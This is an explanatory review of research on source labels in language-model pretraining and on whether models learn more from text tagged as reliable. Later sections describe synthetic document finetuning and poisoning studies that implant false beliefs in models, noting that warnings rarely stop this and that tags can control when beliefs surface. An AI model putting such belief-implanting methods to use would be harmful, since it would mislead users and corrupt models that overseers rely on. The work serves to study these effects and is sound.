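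CTRL expects a code in every prompt. That is a nuisance for a general-purpose model, because most people just type a question.

### How the method works

Gao and colleagues at Princeton addressed this problem with a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. The line gives only the domain name, so every English Wikipedia article has the same label.

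The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model can use the web address to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the address itself. In preliminary tests, adding the address's tokens to the loss made benchmark scores slightly worse.

In the last 10% of training, called the cooldown, the documents appear without their web addresses. The cooldown continues the same learning-rate schedule and uses documents the model hasn't seen before. Without it, the model does badly on ordinary prompts, presumably because every text it has seen began with an address. A model trained without a cooldown averaged 50.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a standard model. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they scored 37.2% and 64.8%.

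Spreading the unlabeled tenth throughout training also worked, averaging 56.4%, but saving it for the end gave 56.7%. A cooldown of 20% did about as well (56.8%), while 30% did slightly worse (56.2%).

After training, the user can leave the label out or use conditional inference, for which the address doesn't have to exist.

### A gain of one point

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, then tested it without labels on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. It averaged 56.7%, one point above the standard model. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels improved the score as much as training on 50% more data. Filtering DCLM a second time for quality, without labels, raised the average to only 56.0%.

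Two of the ten tests, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for 85% of the total improvement, and three of the other eight scores fell. OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, rose by 5.2 points, but its scores are noisy. The standard model scored 50.2% on it after 48 billion tokens, 44.2% after 128 billion and 46.0% at the end.

Gao and colleagues trained each kind of model in full only once. To estimate the noise, they ran the last 10% of the standard model's training three times with different data, and the ten-task average varied by only about 0.1 points. But the three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so this understates how much two separate runs could differ.

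Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. The labeled model was ahead at every checkpoint from 32 billion tokens onward. Labels also helped with C4 (1.1 points) and RefinedWeb (0.8 points). They helped at every model size from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although the smallest model gained only 0.2 points.

The labels did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text, so its higher benchmark scores must have another cause. Its perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 13.3 on unlabeled text, compared with 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. One would expect this if the best prediction without a label is still a mixture over all the sources.

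Part of the benefit may come from the address helping the model ignore the documents before it, rather than from information about the source. Training packs several unrelated documents into one sequence, and Gao and colleagues normally prevented the model from looking back at earlier documents. When they allowed it, the standard model's average fell to 55.0%, but the labeled model's barely changed, at 56.6%.

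### Addresses as prompts

To test conditional inference, Gao and colleagues invented an address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, without trial and error. With these addresses, the labeled model's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's rose from 55.7% to 55.8%.

Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, the labeled model scored 54.7% with no address. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. On three science tests, Fact Monster's address raised scores by 1.1 to 4.0 points, and 4chan's lowered them by 0.6 to 2.9 points.

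This result may arise because the address signals that a question with a correct answer will follow, rather than because the model treats one site as more reliable than the other. Fact Monster publishes quizzes, the benchmarks are quizzes, and most of the invented addresses contain the word "quiz" or "test". An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing two quiz sites, one accurate and one careless, or by using a reliable source that never publishes quizzes.

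The 4chan address also affected accuracy less than one might expect, changing it by no more than three points compared with using no address. Perhaps few 4chan posts discuss school science, so the model has learned little about the mistakes the site's users would make.

Addresses can also change tone. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from the labeled model, prompted with only the Wikipedia address, and an automatic classifier rated them much less toxic than texts generated without it. The address also reduced toxicity in the standard model, though by less. A standard model can learn something about Wikipedia's style from pages that mention its address.

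### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues also varied the labels used in training. In one version, they replaced each domain name with a random string, so every page from the English Wikipedia might begin with "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The table gives the average over the ten benchmarks, again without labels in the prompts.

| Label during training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
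| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the most common 2% of domains, "unknown" for the rest | 56.3 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked exactly as well as real names, so the gain can't come from what the names mean, such as the word "wikipedia" or the fact that universities often use addresses ending in .edu. Meaning still matters for steering, because nobody could invent a useful address for a model trained with random strings in place of names.

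The experiment does not rule out the possibility that the model learns to rely on some sites more than others, because a random string still groups a site's pages together. Suppose one string appears before ten thousand pages from a medical encyclopedia, whose claims agree with one another and with other sites, while another appears before pages from a gossip forum that contradict each other. The model could learn to rely more on pages marked with the first string, even though neither string contains the site's name.

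Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses without choosing between them. The model might learn to prioritize documents from useful sources, which would resemble learning to trust those sources, though a useful source may not be accurate. Or the web addresses might only help the model group the documents, without it learning which groups are better.

Two other rows in the table fit the second hypothesis somewhat better. Labels such as "technology leader biography", which describe a page's content and genre but not its publisher, did almost as well as addresses. The score also dropped when only common domains had labels, so labels on rare domains seem to help. The domains that lost their labels had roughly 100 pages or fewer each, which gives the model little chance to learn how reliable a site is. But these differences are a few tenths of a point between single runs, too small to decide between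 the hypotheses.

The topic labels were for analysis only. Producing them took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, as much as training the model, while the web addresses took none.

The address labels named the domains that DCLM's documents came from. Wikipedia was the most common, with 0.256% of the documents, followed by the programming forum Stack Overflow and the Guardian. Reddit was also in the top 50. RefinedWeb's blocklist excludes both Wikipedia and Reddit, so DCLM's builders can't have applied all of it. The blocklist therefore explains less of DCLM's shortage of academic text than the description of its rules suggested.

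### What happens with short prompts

Labels may make a model worse at working out the source without them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi and colleagues tested this with artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each label revealed.

Each sentence came from a grammar that built it up in five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each level, which makes 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A label could name the rules used at the first level, the first three or all five. Half of the training sentences had a label and half had blanks in its place. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically. The table shows the share of correct completions.

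| Levels that the label named | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

The models trained on detailed labels almost always failed with five-token prompts. Their performance largely recovered with ten tokens, and with 25 they did slightly better than the model trained without labels.

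Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a sum like the mixture formula for sources, but over labels instead of sources. The model has to infer the label from the prompt, then predict the text from the prompt and the label. When a training sentence includes its label, the model is trained only on the second step, whereas a model without labels is always trained on both. The labeled model therefore becomes good at continuing a sentence once it has identified the grammar, but poor at identifying the grammar from a few tokens. A longer prompt makes the label easy to infer, so the labeled model can then benefit from its better predictions.

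The models' activations support this account. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from these activations. With five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of labels, but did clearly better on the model trained without labels. Most of the gap was gone at 50 tokens.

After five tokens, the losses of all four models were within 0.0001 of each other, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the labeled models had identified the grammar incorrectly at that point, they should also have been worse at predicting the next token. A completion counts as correct only if the whole sentence is grammatical, so completion accuracy may reveal small weaknesses that don't show up in the average loss, but the paper doesn't establish that this happened.

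The finding suggests a risk in using source labels, because ordinary questions are often short. "What color is the blood in your veins?" contains few clues about whether a textbook or a forum post should follow. If training with labels weakens a model's ability to use such clues, the model could lose accuracy on the questions the labels were meant to help with. But five tokens of an artificial language can't be converted into a number of English words, so only experiments with real text can show how serious the problem is.

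### Real text and finer labels

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) of EPFL, a Swiss university, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They put labels before 90% of the documents and mixed the unlabeled 10% in throughout. The labels were full web addresses, FineWeb-Edu quality scores rounded to whole numbers, and the topics and formats defined by Wettig and colleagues. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks, with no labels in the prompts.

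| Label during training | No worked examples (%) | Five worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Rounded quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Full address and rounded quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address with a cooldown (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

With five examples in the prompt, addresses raised the average by 1.1 points, and the model trained with them matched the standard one after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the gain was 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much. This agrees with Higuchi and colleagues' finding that labels help more when the prompt is longer, but even without examples, the model trained with addresses did no worse than the standard one.

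Of the labels, the quality score seems closest to reliability, and it didn't help. However, the score was coarse, with only three values left after FineWeb-Edu's cutoff, and it measures educational value rather than accuracy.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version averaged 46.7% with five examples, the same as standard training, and 46.2% without examples. They suggest that the different corpus, model or testing software might be responsible. The corpus alone does not explain the difference well, because full addresses helped on the same corpus when the unlabeled documents were spread throughout training.

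*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested more detailed labels. Keeping the first decimal of the quality score, so that a page might be labeled 37 instead of 4, raised the five-example average from 46.7% to 47.3%. Topic and format descriptions that a language model wrote without a fixed list of categories also gave 47.3%, and full addresses gave 47.7%. These three results are averages over three runs, but the standard model's scores probably come from a single run, since they are identical to those in the first paper.

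Labels seem to be useful only if they are specific, but adding more information doesn't always help. A model given both the address and the detailed quality score learned faster at first but ended up about as good as a model trained the standard way.

Testing parts of the address separately shows roughly how much of the benefit comes from naming the source. In en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata, the domain names the publisher, and the rest gives the subject of the page. The domain alone gave 47.2%, half the gain from the full address. The rest of the address alone gave 46.9%, and "https://" alone gave 46.6%, which is no gain. So a full address is partly a source label and partly a short summary of the page. The summary makes the text easier to predict, which may be why full addresses lowered the training loss in both EPFL papers.

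The most puzzling result is that labels carrying no information about the source also helped. *Beyond URLs* describes a model trained with the same five new tokens before almost every document. It averaged 47.1%, an improvement nearly half as large as the one from full addresses. The model paid less attention to one of the five tokens when the text was of high quality, so the tokens seem to have given it a place to store what it had inferred about the text. Some of the benefit of source labels could therefore come from the extra tokens themselves, although the two empty markers in the first paper had no effect.

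Labels can also go after the text, where they can't help the model predict it. The model then has to predict the label from the document, the skill that labels at the start appeared to weaken in the artificial languages. Putting labels at the end gave 47.3% when they were detailed topics and formats, but only 46.8% when they were addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues did not test whether labels at the end help with short prompts.

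In a test of what the models had learned about documents, classifiers that read the activations of a model trained with addresses recognized an article's author and a page's quality score better than classifiers that read the standard model's activations. This directly supports the fourth premise. Since "quality" again means educational value, it doesn't show that the model could recognize accurate pages.

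### A large model and local news

At least one developer, the Chinese company StepFun, has used labels at a much larger scale. The model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. StepFun trained it on 17.2 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as much text as in the experiments at Princeton and EPFL.

StepFun began each training document with a readable label giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the loss included the label, so the model also learned to predict it. After that, StepFun kept the label in the text but removed it from the loss, reasoning that the model had already learned to use it. Gao and colleagues had found that training on a label's tokens was slightly harmful, but they did not test removing those tokens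 from the loss partway through training.

StepFun describes the labels but reports no comparison with a model trained without them. The base model answered 31.6% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, more than a DeepSeek model three times its size, but the two differ in data, design and training methods, so the score can't be attributed to the labels. It shows only that a model trained with the labels can be competitive.

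Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, ran a controlled comparison that came closer to testing factual accuracy, using questions whose answers depend on the country. A model trained on text about many school systems may say that the school year starts in September, which is right for the United States and wrong for Australia. It may have learned both dates without being able to tell which one the user needs.

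Researchers trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, using one version of the data that put each article's web address, country and continent before its text and another that left them out. Their test included 1,700 questions, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", each paired with two countries that have different answers. For each pair, they measured whether changing the country in the prompt shifted the model's preference toward that country's correct answer.

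Both versions received the country in the prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. Training with labels raised the share of successful switches from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion. Increasing the model's size had a much larger effect than adding labels, but even the larger labeled model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs.

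The gains in accuracy look bigger. On the same kind of question, labels raised the share of correct answers by 6.7 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.2 in the larger one. But these figures compare a model with labels in both training and prompts to a model with labels in neither. Much of the gain may come from the second model's prompts not specifying which country the question was about.

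Models given only the web address predicted new articles nearly as well as models given the address, country and continent, probably because many news sites have a national ending such as .au or a place name in their address. But labels could not make up for missing text. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, the model became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.

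Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, and none had more than 3 billion parameters, but their result is still the clearest evidence that a model can learn to link facts to their origin. Reliability is harder to handle this way, because someone who asks about blood may not know which sources are right, whereas someone who asks about the census can tell the model which country they live in.

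### Did anyone measure factual errors?

None of these papers measured how often a labeled model makes false statements when it writes freely. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the right answer from a short list, and a higher score can come from better reasoning or familiarity with quizzes, not only from better knowledge. Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their ten tests, but in its multiple-choice form. MAPLE's questions are factual, but they test whether a model can choose between answers that are each true somewhere.

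Fan and colleagues came closest to evaluating free text. They had their models continue 50 openings about health and 50 about history, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The paper reports only a single combined score, so readers cannot tell whether correctness improved. GPT-4o's comments also suggest that it rewarded detail, even though a more detailed passage has more places for errors. For example, it gave a 9 to a passage it described as the most comprehensive and informative.

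Just adding a label made little difference to these ratings. On health openings, the model trained with addresses scored 8.19 without one and 8.14 with that of Medical Xpress, a medical news site. The researchers then exaggerated the label's effect. For each possible next token, they calculated

score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

where γ = 1 is ordinary conditional inference and a larger γ pushes the text further toward the label. With γ = 1.5, the health rating rose to 8.70. On history, the address of Encyclopaedia Britannica raised the rating from 5.70 to 5.80 in the ordinary way and to 6.73 with the exaggerated effect.

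Labels for topic and format produced the best ratings, although they had not improved benchmark scores. With γ = 1.5, the ratings reached 9.07 on health and 7.15 on history. A label can therefore steer a model's output without speeding up its training.

Steering can also produce falsehoods. With the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's killers objected to "his taste in makeup". A silly answer is to be expected with that label, so a respectable address is a fairer test. Given the Medical Xpress address and the opening "Paris is known for", the model wrote about 150 years of medical excellence and listed among the city's achievements the discoveries of insulin and the X-ray, which were made in Toronto and Würzburg respectively.

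## Whether models learn more from text labelled as reliable

A source label could change only what a model writes when the label is in the prompt, as the Medical Xpress address did with Paris. Or it could change how much the model learns from the labeled text, so that even its answers to ordinary questions draw more on good sources. The fourth premise matters much more if labels have the second effect, because most questions come without a label.

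Experiments with artificial text show that models can learn more from text labelled as reliable. In one, a model learned slightly more from text with a tag that had previously marked reliable text. In another, models stored many more facts when a tag distinguished useful text from junk. But models have also learned false claims from documents containing explicit warnings that the claims were false, so merely labelling a document as unreliable may have little effect.

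Researchers in this field often write that a model believes a claim. They usually mean that it answers and acts as if the claim were true.

### Tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn which of two sources to rely on. They took Pythia 2.8B, a pretrained open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on short artificial texts about 4,000 famous people. In nearly all of these texts, a random string such as "xyz" replaced the person's name, and each person kept the same string throughout.

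Some texts were definitions, each with a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra. The tag, "qwerty", is a random string like the alias, so the model can't know from pretraining what it means. Other texts were questions with answers, such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Each person had six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

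Definitions and questions were always separate training examples. A definition could therefore help the model with a question only if the model remembered it.

The first stage of training used two tags, one reliable and one unreliable. The reliable tag introduced the definitions of 1,000 people, and the answers about their aliases always fitted the person named. The unreliable tag introduced the definitions of 1,000 others, and the answers never fitted. For instance, an unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. Remembering a definition therefore made the answers easier to predict only if it had the reliable tag.

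The second stage contained new definitions and no questions. Definitions for 320 new people had the reliable tag, and definitions for another 320 had the unreliable tag. The researchers then asked the model all six questions about each alias, without any tag, and scored the answers against the person in the definition. This stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, so any difference had to come from what it had learned in the first stage.

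The model answered more questions correctly about the people introduced with the reliable tag. The paper plots this gap but doesn't give a number for it, and describes the differences as "small but significant". The results are averages over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groups of people, so a peculiarity of one random string can't explain them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how much to learn from each tag through ordinary training.

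The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition. The model could evidently predict the unreliable definitions about as well as the reliable ones, but it used them less when it answered questions. The questions had no label, so this is the kind of effect that the argument for source labels depends on, though the mixture formula for sources doesn't predict it.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which two named news sources gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which matched one news source more often than the other. When tested on the remaining chatbots, the model gave the more reliable source's answer in every condition. This is close to the textbook and forum post case, because the sources disagree and the model has to infer from other text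 which one is usually right.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both results as inference to an explanation. A source's reliability would explain why the answers in the training data fit its statements, so the model behaves as if it had concluded that the source is reliable.

### Limits of the learned trust

In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on people whose definitions were tagged as unreliable than on people with no definition. It had learned some of the false links between aliases and names, even though they made the training questions harder to predict. The researchers suggest that seeing an alias next to a name was enough for the model to associate the two.

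The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger when the researchers asked a more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?", than on the other questions. But the second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, and it learned these better than the ones with the reliable tag. On this test, the unreliable tag had reduced learning, but there was no sign that the reliable tag had increased it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model learned definitions with the reliable tag better than those with the new one.

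Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was true. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether the definition agreed with the answers to the training questions. The tags had more effect as they became more informative. When they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions tagged as reliable more than true definitions tagged as unreliable, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

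A label could therefore help a good source spread its few mistakes, such as a retracted paper in a sound journal.

In this experiment, "reliable" meant that a definition agreed with the other training data. On the web, a conspiracy site may agree with many other pages, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that prevalent misconceptions could mislead a model in this way. If thirty of the forty pages about veins give the answer "blue", a forum that gives the same answer will look like the reliable source.

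The effect appears in several kinds of model, though not consistently. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size, probably in part because larger models have learned more about the famous people. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models, a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and an image classifier. The evidence was mixed for T5-3B, which has a different design. After two-stage training, it showed the effect for famous people but apparently not for books and films.

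The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from text that states "A is B". Web pages state facts in different orders, so tests with a fixed sentence pattern may poorly predict the size of the effect in pretraining.

### Why training might favor one tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which are compatible. The first concerns gradients. A gradient shows how each of the model's parameters affects the loss on an example, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the model takes one small step on a definition, whose gradient is g_d. The loss on a related question, whose gradient is g_q, changes to approximately

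L_q(θ − η g_d) ≈ L_q(θ) − η g_d · g_q

where η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without any effect on the answer.

The hypothesis is that the first stage aligned the gradients of definitions and questions more for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. The researchers tested this before the second stage, using people the model had not yet trained on. The two gradients were more similar in direction when the definitions had the reliable tag. The squared distance between them was no smaller, and possibly larger, which the researchers attribute to the reliable definitions having larger gradients.

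This alignment might come from training on small batches. Models usually update their parameters after each batch of examples, and earlier theoretical work found that small batches favor solutions where gradients from different examples agree. The effect did weaken as batches grew, and it almost disappeared when one batch contained all of the roughly 16,000 training examples. But the model also did worse on everything else at that size, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. The result is also hard to apply to pretraining, where a batch may contain millions of tokens and still be a tiny fraction of the corpus.

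In the second proposed mechanism, selective retrieval, the model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, then learn to retrieve only the reliable kind when it answers a question. New definitions with the reliable tag would be stored like earlier definitions with that tag, so the model would retrieve them too.

To test this, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's activations as it processed a question about an alias. With the usual word order, the classifier could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. The model therefore probably does not check the tag before answering. The researchers consider a weaker version plausible, in which the model always retrieves from where reliable definitions are stored and gets only noise if nothing is there.

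If either mechanism is right, a label affects learning only after the model has seen enough evidence of what the label means. This would fit the Princeton result that random strings worked as well as real addresses.

### Useful biographies among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect from a single token, but they measured how many facts a model stores, not which of two claims it accepts. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of invented people that gave facts such as birth date, university and employer. Each fact could appear in 50 sentence patterns, so the models could not just memorize fixed sentences.

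Because the researchers generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information a model had stored. A birth date with 67,200 equally likely values contains about 16 bits of information (log₂ 67,200), and a whole biography contains about 48 bits, excluding the name. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit after 100 times.

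The researchers then made the useful biographies only one-eighth of the training text. The rest was junk, describing people drawn from a set of 100 million. In a run where the useful biographies covered 200,000 people, each person in the junk set appeared 0.2 times on average, so the models had almost no chance to learn about them. The table shows how much less useful knowledge the models could store than models trained 100 times on each fact without any junk.

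| Junk | Special token before useful text | Times each useful fact appeared | Stored knowledge divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 20 |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 3 |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 1.5 |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | No | 100 | 1 (no loss) |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 2 |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 1 (no loss) |

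The junk cut the stored knowledge to a twentieth, although the models saw the useful facts just as often as before. Much longer training recovered most of the loss, but models that saw each useful fact 1,000 times still stored less than the comparison models, despite 80 times as much training. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography, without telling the models what it meant, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

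The junk consisted of the same kind of biographies as the useful text, but about different people. None of it was false or contradicted the useful facts. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model use its limited capacity for some facts instead of others, but not that a label can help it choose the true claim when two conflict.

The useful text differed from the junk only in how often its facts recurred. By that standard, a myth on thousands of gossip pages is useful and a correct measurement in one thesis is junk. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note this as a difference from their own work, where usefulness meant consistency with other data. The token also worked when the researchers put it before the junk instead of the useful text, so it only has to let the model tell the two kinds of text apart, whichever kind it marks.

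Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that putting domain names before web pages would significantly increase the knowledge a model can store. This goes beyond what they tested, which was a single token that perfectly separated two kinds of text. There are millions of real domains, most with few pages, and nearly all mix facts worth learning with text that isn't worth learning. Real addresses have helped far less, raising scores by about one point on the benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used.

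The result is nevertheless the best reason to think that labels could reduce some fabrications, because a model that stores more facts has to guess less often. But the improvement applies to facts that appear a hundred times or more in the training data, whereas the theoretical bound on errors concerns facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once.

### Documents that warn they are false

A small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested that a plain warning does not teach a model which text to rely on any better than a random tag does. They trained a model only on new definitions, with "is" or "is not" in place of the tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the definition used "is", but no better at answering questions about facts such as the person's country.

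In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested warnings on longer and more realistic text. They used synthetic document finetuning, a method for giving a model a false belief. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as true, and a second model then trains on them. In most experiments, the second model was Llama 3.3 70B, already post-trained, and it trained on 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

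Without warnings, the method worked well for all but the most absurd claims. A model trained on text that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote recipes or software for an oven. Models usually still gave the false claims after several turns of counterarguments from another model.

The researchers then began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false claims. Neither warning had much effect, except on claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A more conspicuous notice, which attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet the models easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly.

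Credible names had little effect on learning either. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and models trained on each version believed the false claims to about the same degree. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the reduction is uncertain. However, Schuster and colleagues found that models favor institutions over individuals when documents in a prompt conflict. Models may therefore use a source's standing when interpreting a prompt but not when learning from training documents.

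Some warnings that a document is false may work better than others. In a LessWrong post, gabeorosan describes fine-tuning experiments prompted by a paper on "negation neglect", and reports that models mostly ignored a statement that a document was false, but that attributing the document to a known fiction author or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false significantly reduced belief in it. One possible reason is that web text contains many novels and expert rebuttals but few documents that open with a statement that they are false. The post gives only a brief summary of the experiments, so the result is not yet established.

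Slocum and colleagues did stop their models from learning the false claims by putting the claims into example conversations, where they told the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the trained models did not show the false beliefs. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the models role-play but not how they normally answer, which resembles Joshi and colleagues' idea that models keep truthful and untruthful personas apart. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, which make up most pretraining data.

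A difference in the training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiments on random tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on thousands of answers that contradicted the definitions carrying the unreliable tag, so relying on those definitions made its predictions worse. In the experiments with warnings, no other training text contradicted the false claims. The only other evidence against them was what the model had learned in pretraining, and the warnings helped only where that evidence was strongest.

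A label's history of appearing with accurate or inaccurate text in the training data may therefore matter more than how clear its meaning is. If so, web addresses should work better than tags such as "unreliable", as long as a site's errors contradict what most other text states. Errors that repeat popular myths often don't.

### When a claim stays with its label

Even if a model learns a false claim, a label might keep the claim out of its ordinary answers. Slocum and colleagues used a neutral label for a related purpose, putting a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. Models trained without the marker tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. Adding the marker made this much less common, but the models still gave the false answer when asked about the claim.

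Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that the outcome can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They wanted the model to accept the fact only when the tag was present.

They compared three learning rates. When the false fact was in the tag, the model accepted it equally often at all three rates, within 64 training steps. Without the tag, training at the lowest rate did not change the model's belief, but training at two and four times that rate made it believe the false facts.

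A web address would probably do less than this tag to keep a model from absorbing false claims, because an address such as a gossip forum's doesn't reveal what a post will claim. The tag stated the false fact, so the model could predict much of each document from the tag, which reduced the need to store the fact in its parameters.

After training on 10,000 facts, the model also accepted most new false facts that the researchers put in the tag. On simple questions, it answered as if the fact were true, without mentioning the tag, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Training can therefore give a label strong control over what a model asserts. But when a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the model gave it up more often than models that had learned the same claim directly from documents.

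These findings all depend on how researchers measure belief, and direct questions can be misleading. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a game called Guess the Capital, which turned factual answers into a choice of card, their rate of false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than that of models trained on matching true documents. The slight advantage of the reliable tag was measured with short factual questions, so it too might shrink when a model has to act on what it learned.

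Direct questions can also fail to detect misinformation that a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts that exaggerated how many people police had arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models' answers no longer included the inflated number but still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Researchers who tested only for the number would have concluded that those models were free of the misinformation.

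## Direct tests of source labels on factual errors

A model could tell its sources apart and still give just as many false answers. The main evidence that labels reduce false answers comes from *KoCo*, where a small model scored higher on TruthfulQA when a label for a respectable source came before the question. Without a label, its score was almost the same as before the labeled training. The label that helped most also matched the test's question-and-answer format, so the improvement may have little to do with the source's reliability.

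Other experiments measured errors about names, quotations from Wikipedia, answers based on retrieved documents, and citations. Some labels clearly reduced factual errors, but the largest reductions came from labels that identified a text's subject or from training models specifically to use the labels.

### KoCo's labels and training

Li and colleagues' method, KoCo ("knowledge coordinate conditioning"), puts a label before each document, such as "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". They started with the 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues had trained with web addresses, and trained it on another 8 billion tokens of DCLM with these labels. As in MeCo, they computed the loss only on the document's tokens.

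The training labels probably contained more than this example does. The tagging model's instructions include adding the page's web domain and describing the text's importance and field of knowledge. Their sample label, for a text on Newton's second law, gives the source as a Q&A forum, adds the address physics.stackexchange.com, and describes the content as a core principle of basic physics. Web addresses and topic descriptions can each help a model on their own, so KoCo's gains can't be credited to the source type alone.

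The table compares KoCo with the starting model and with two ways of continuing its training without labels. None of the prompts contained a label.

| Model | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.42 | 36.33 |
| Further training without labels | 51.64 | 35.24 |
| Further training without labels, on the half that DCLM's classifier ranked highest | 52.36 | 35.53 |
| Further training with KoCo labels | 53.48 | 36.61 |

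Compared with training on the same text without labels, KoCo raised the average by 1.84 points and improved all ten scores. Compared with the starting model, it raised the average by 1.06 points, and about half of that came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as those about format. On TruthfulQA, KoCo gained only 0.28 points over the starting model. Further training without labels lowered the TruthfulQA score, and most of KoCo's advantage over that training came from avoiding the drop.

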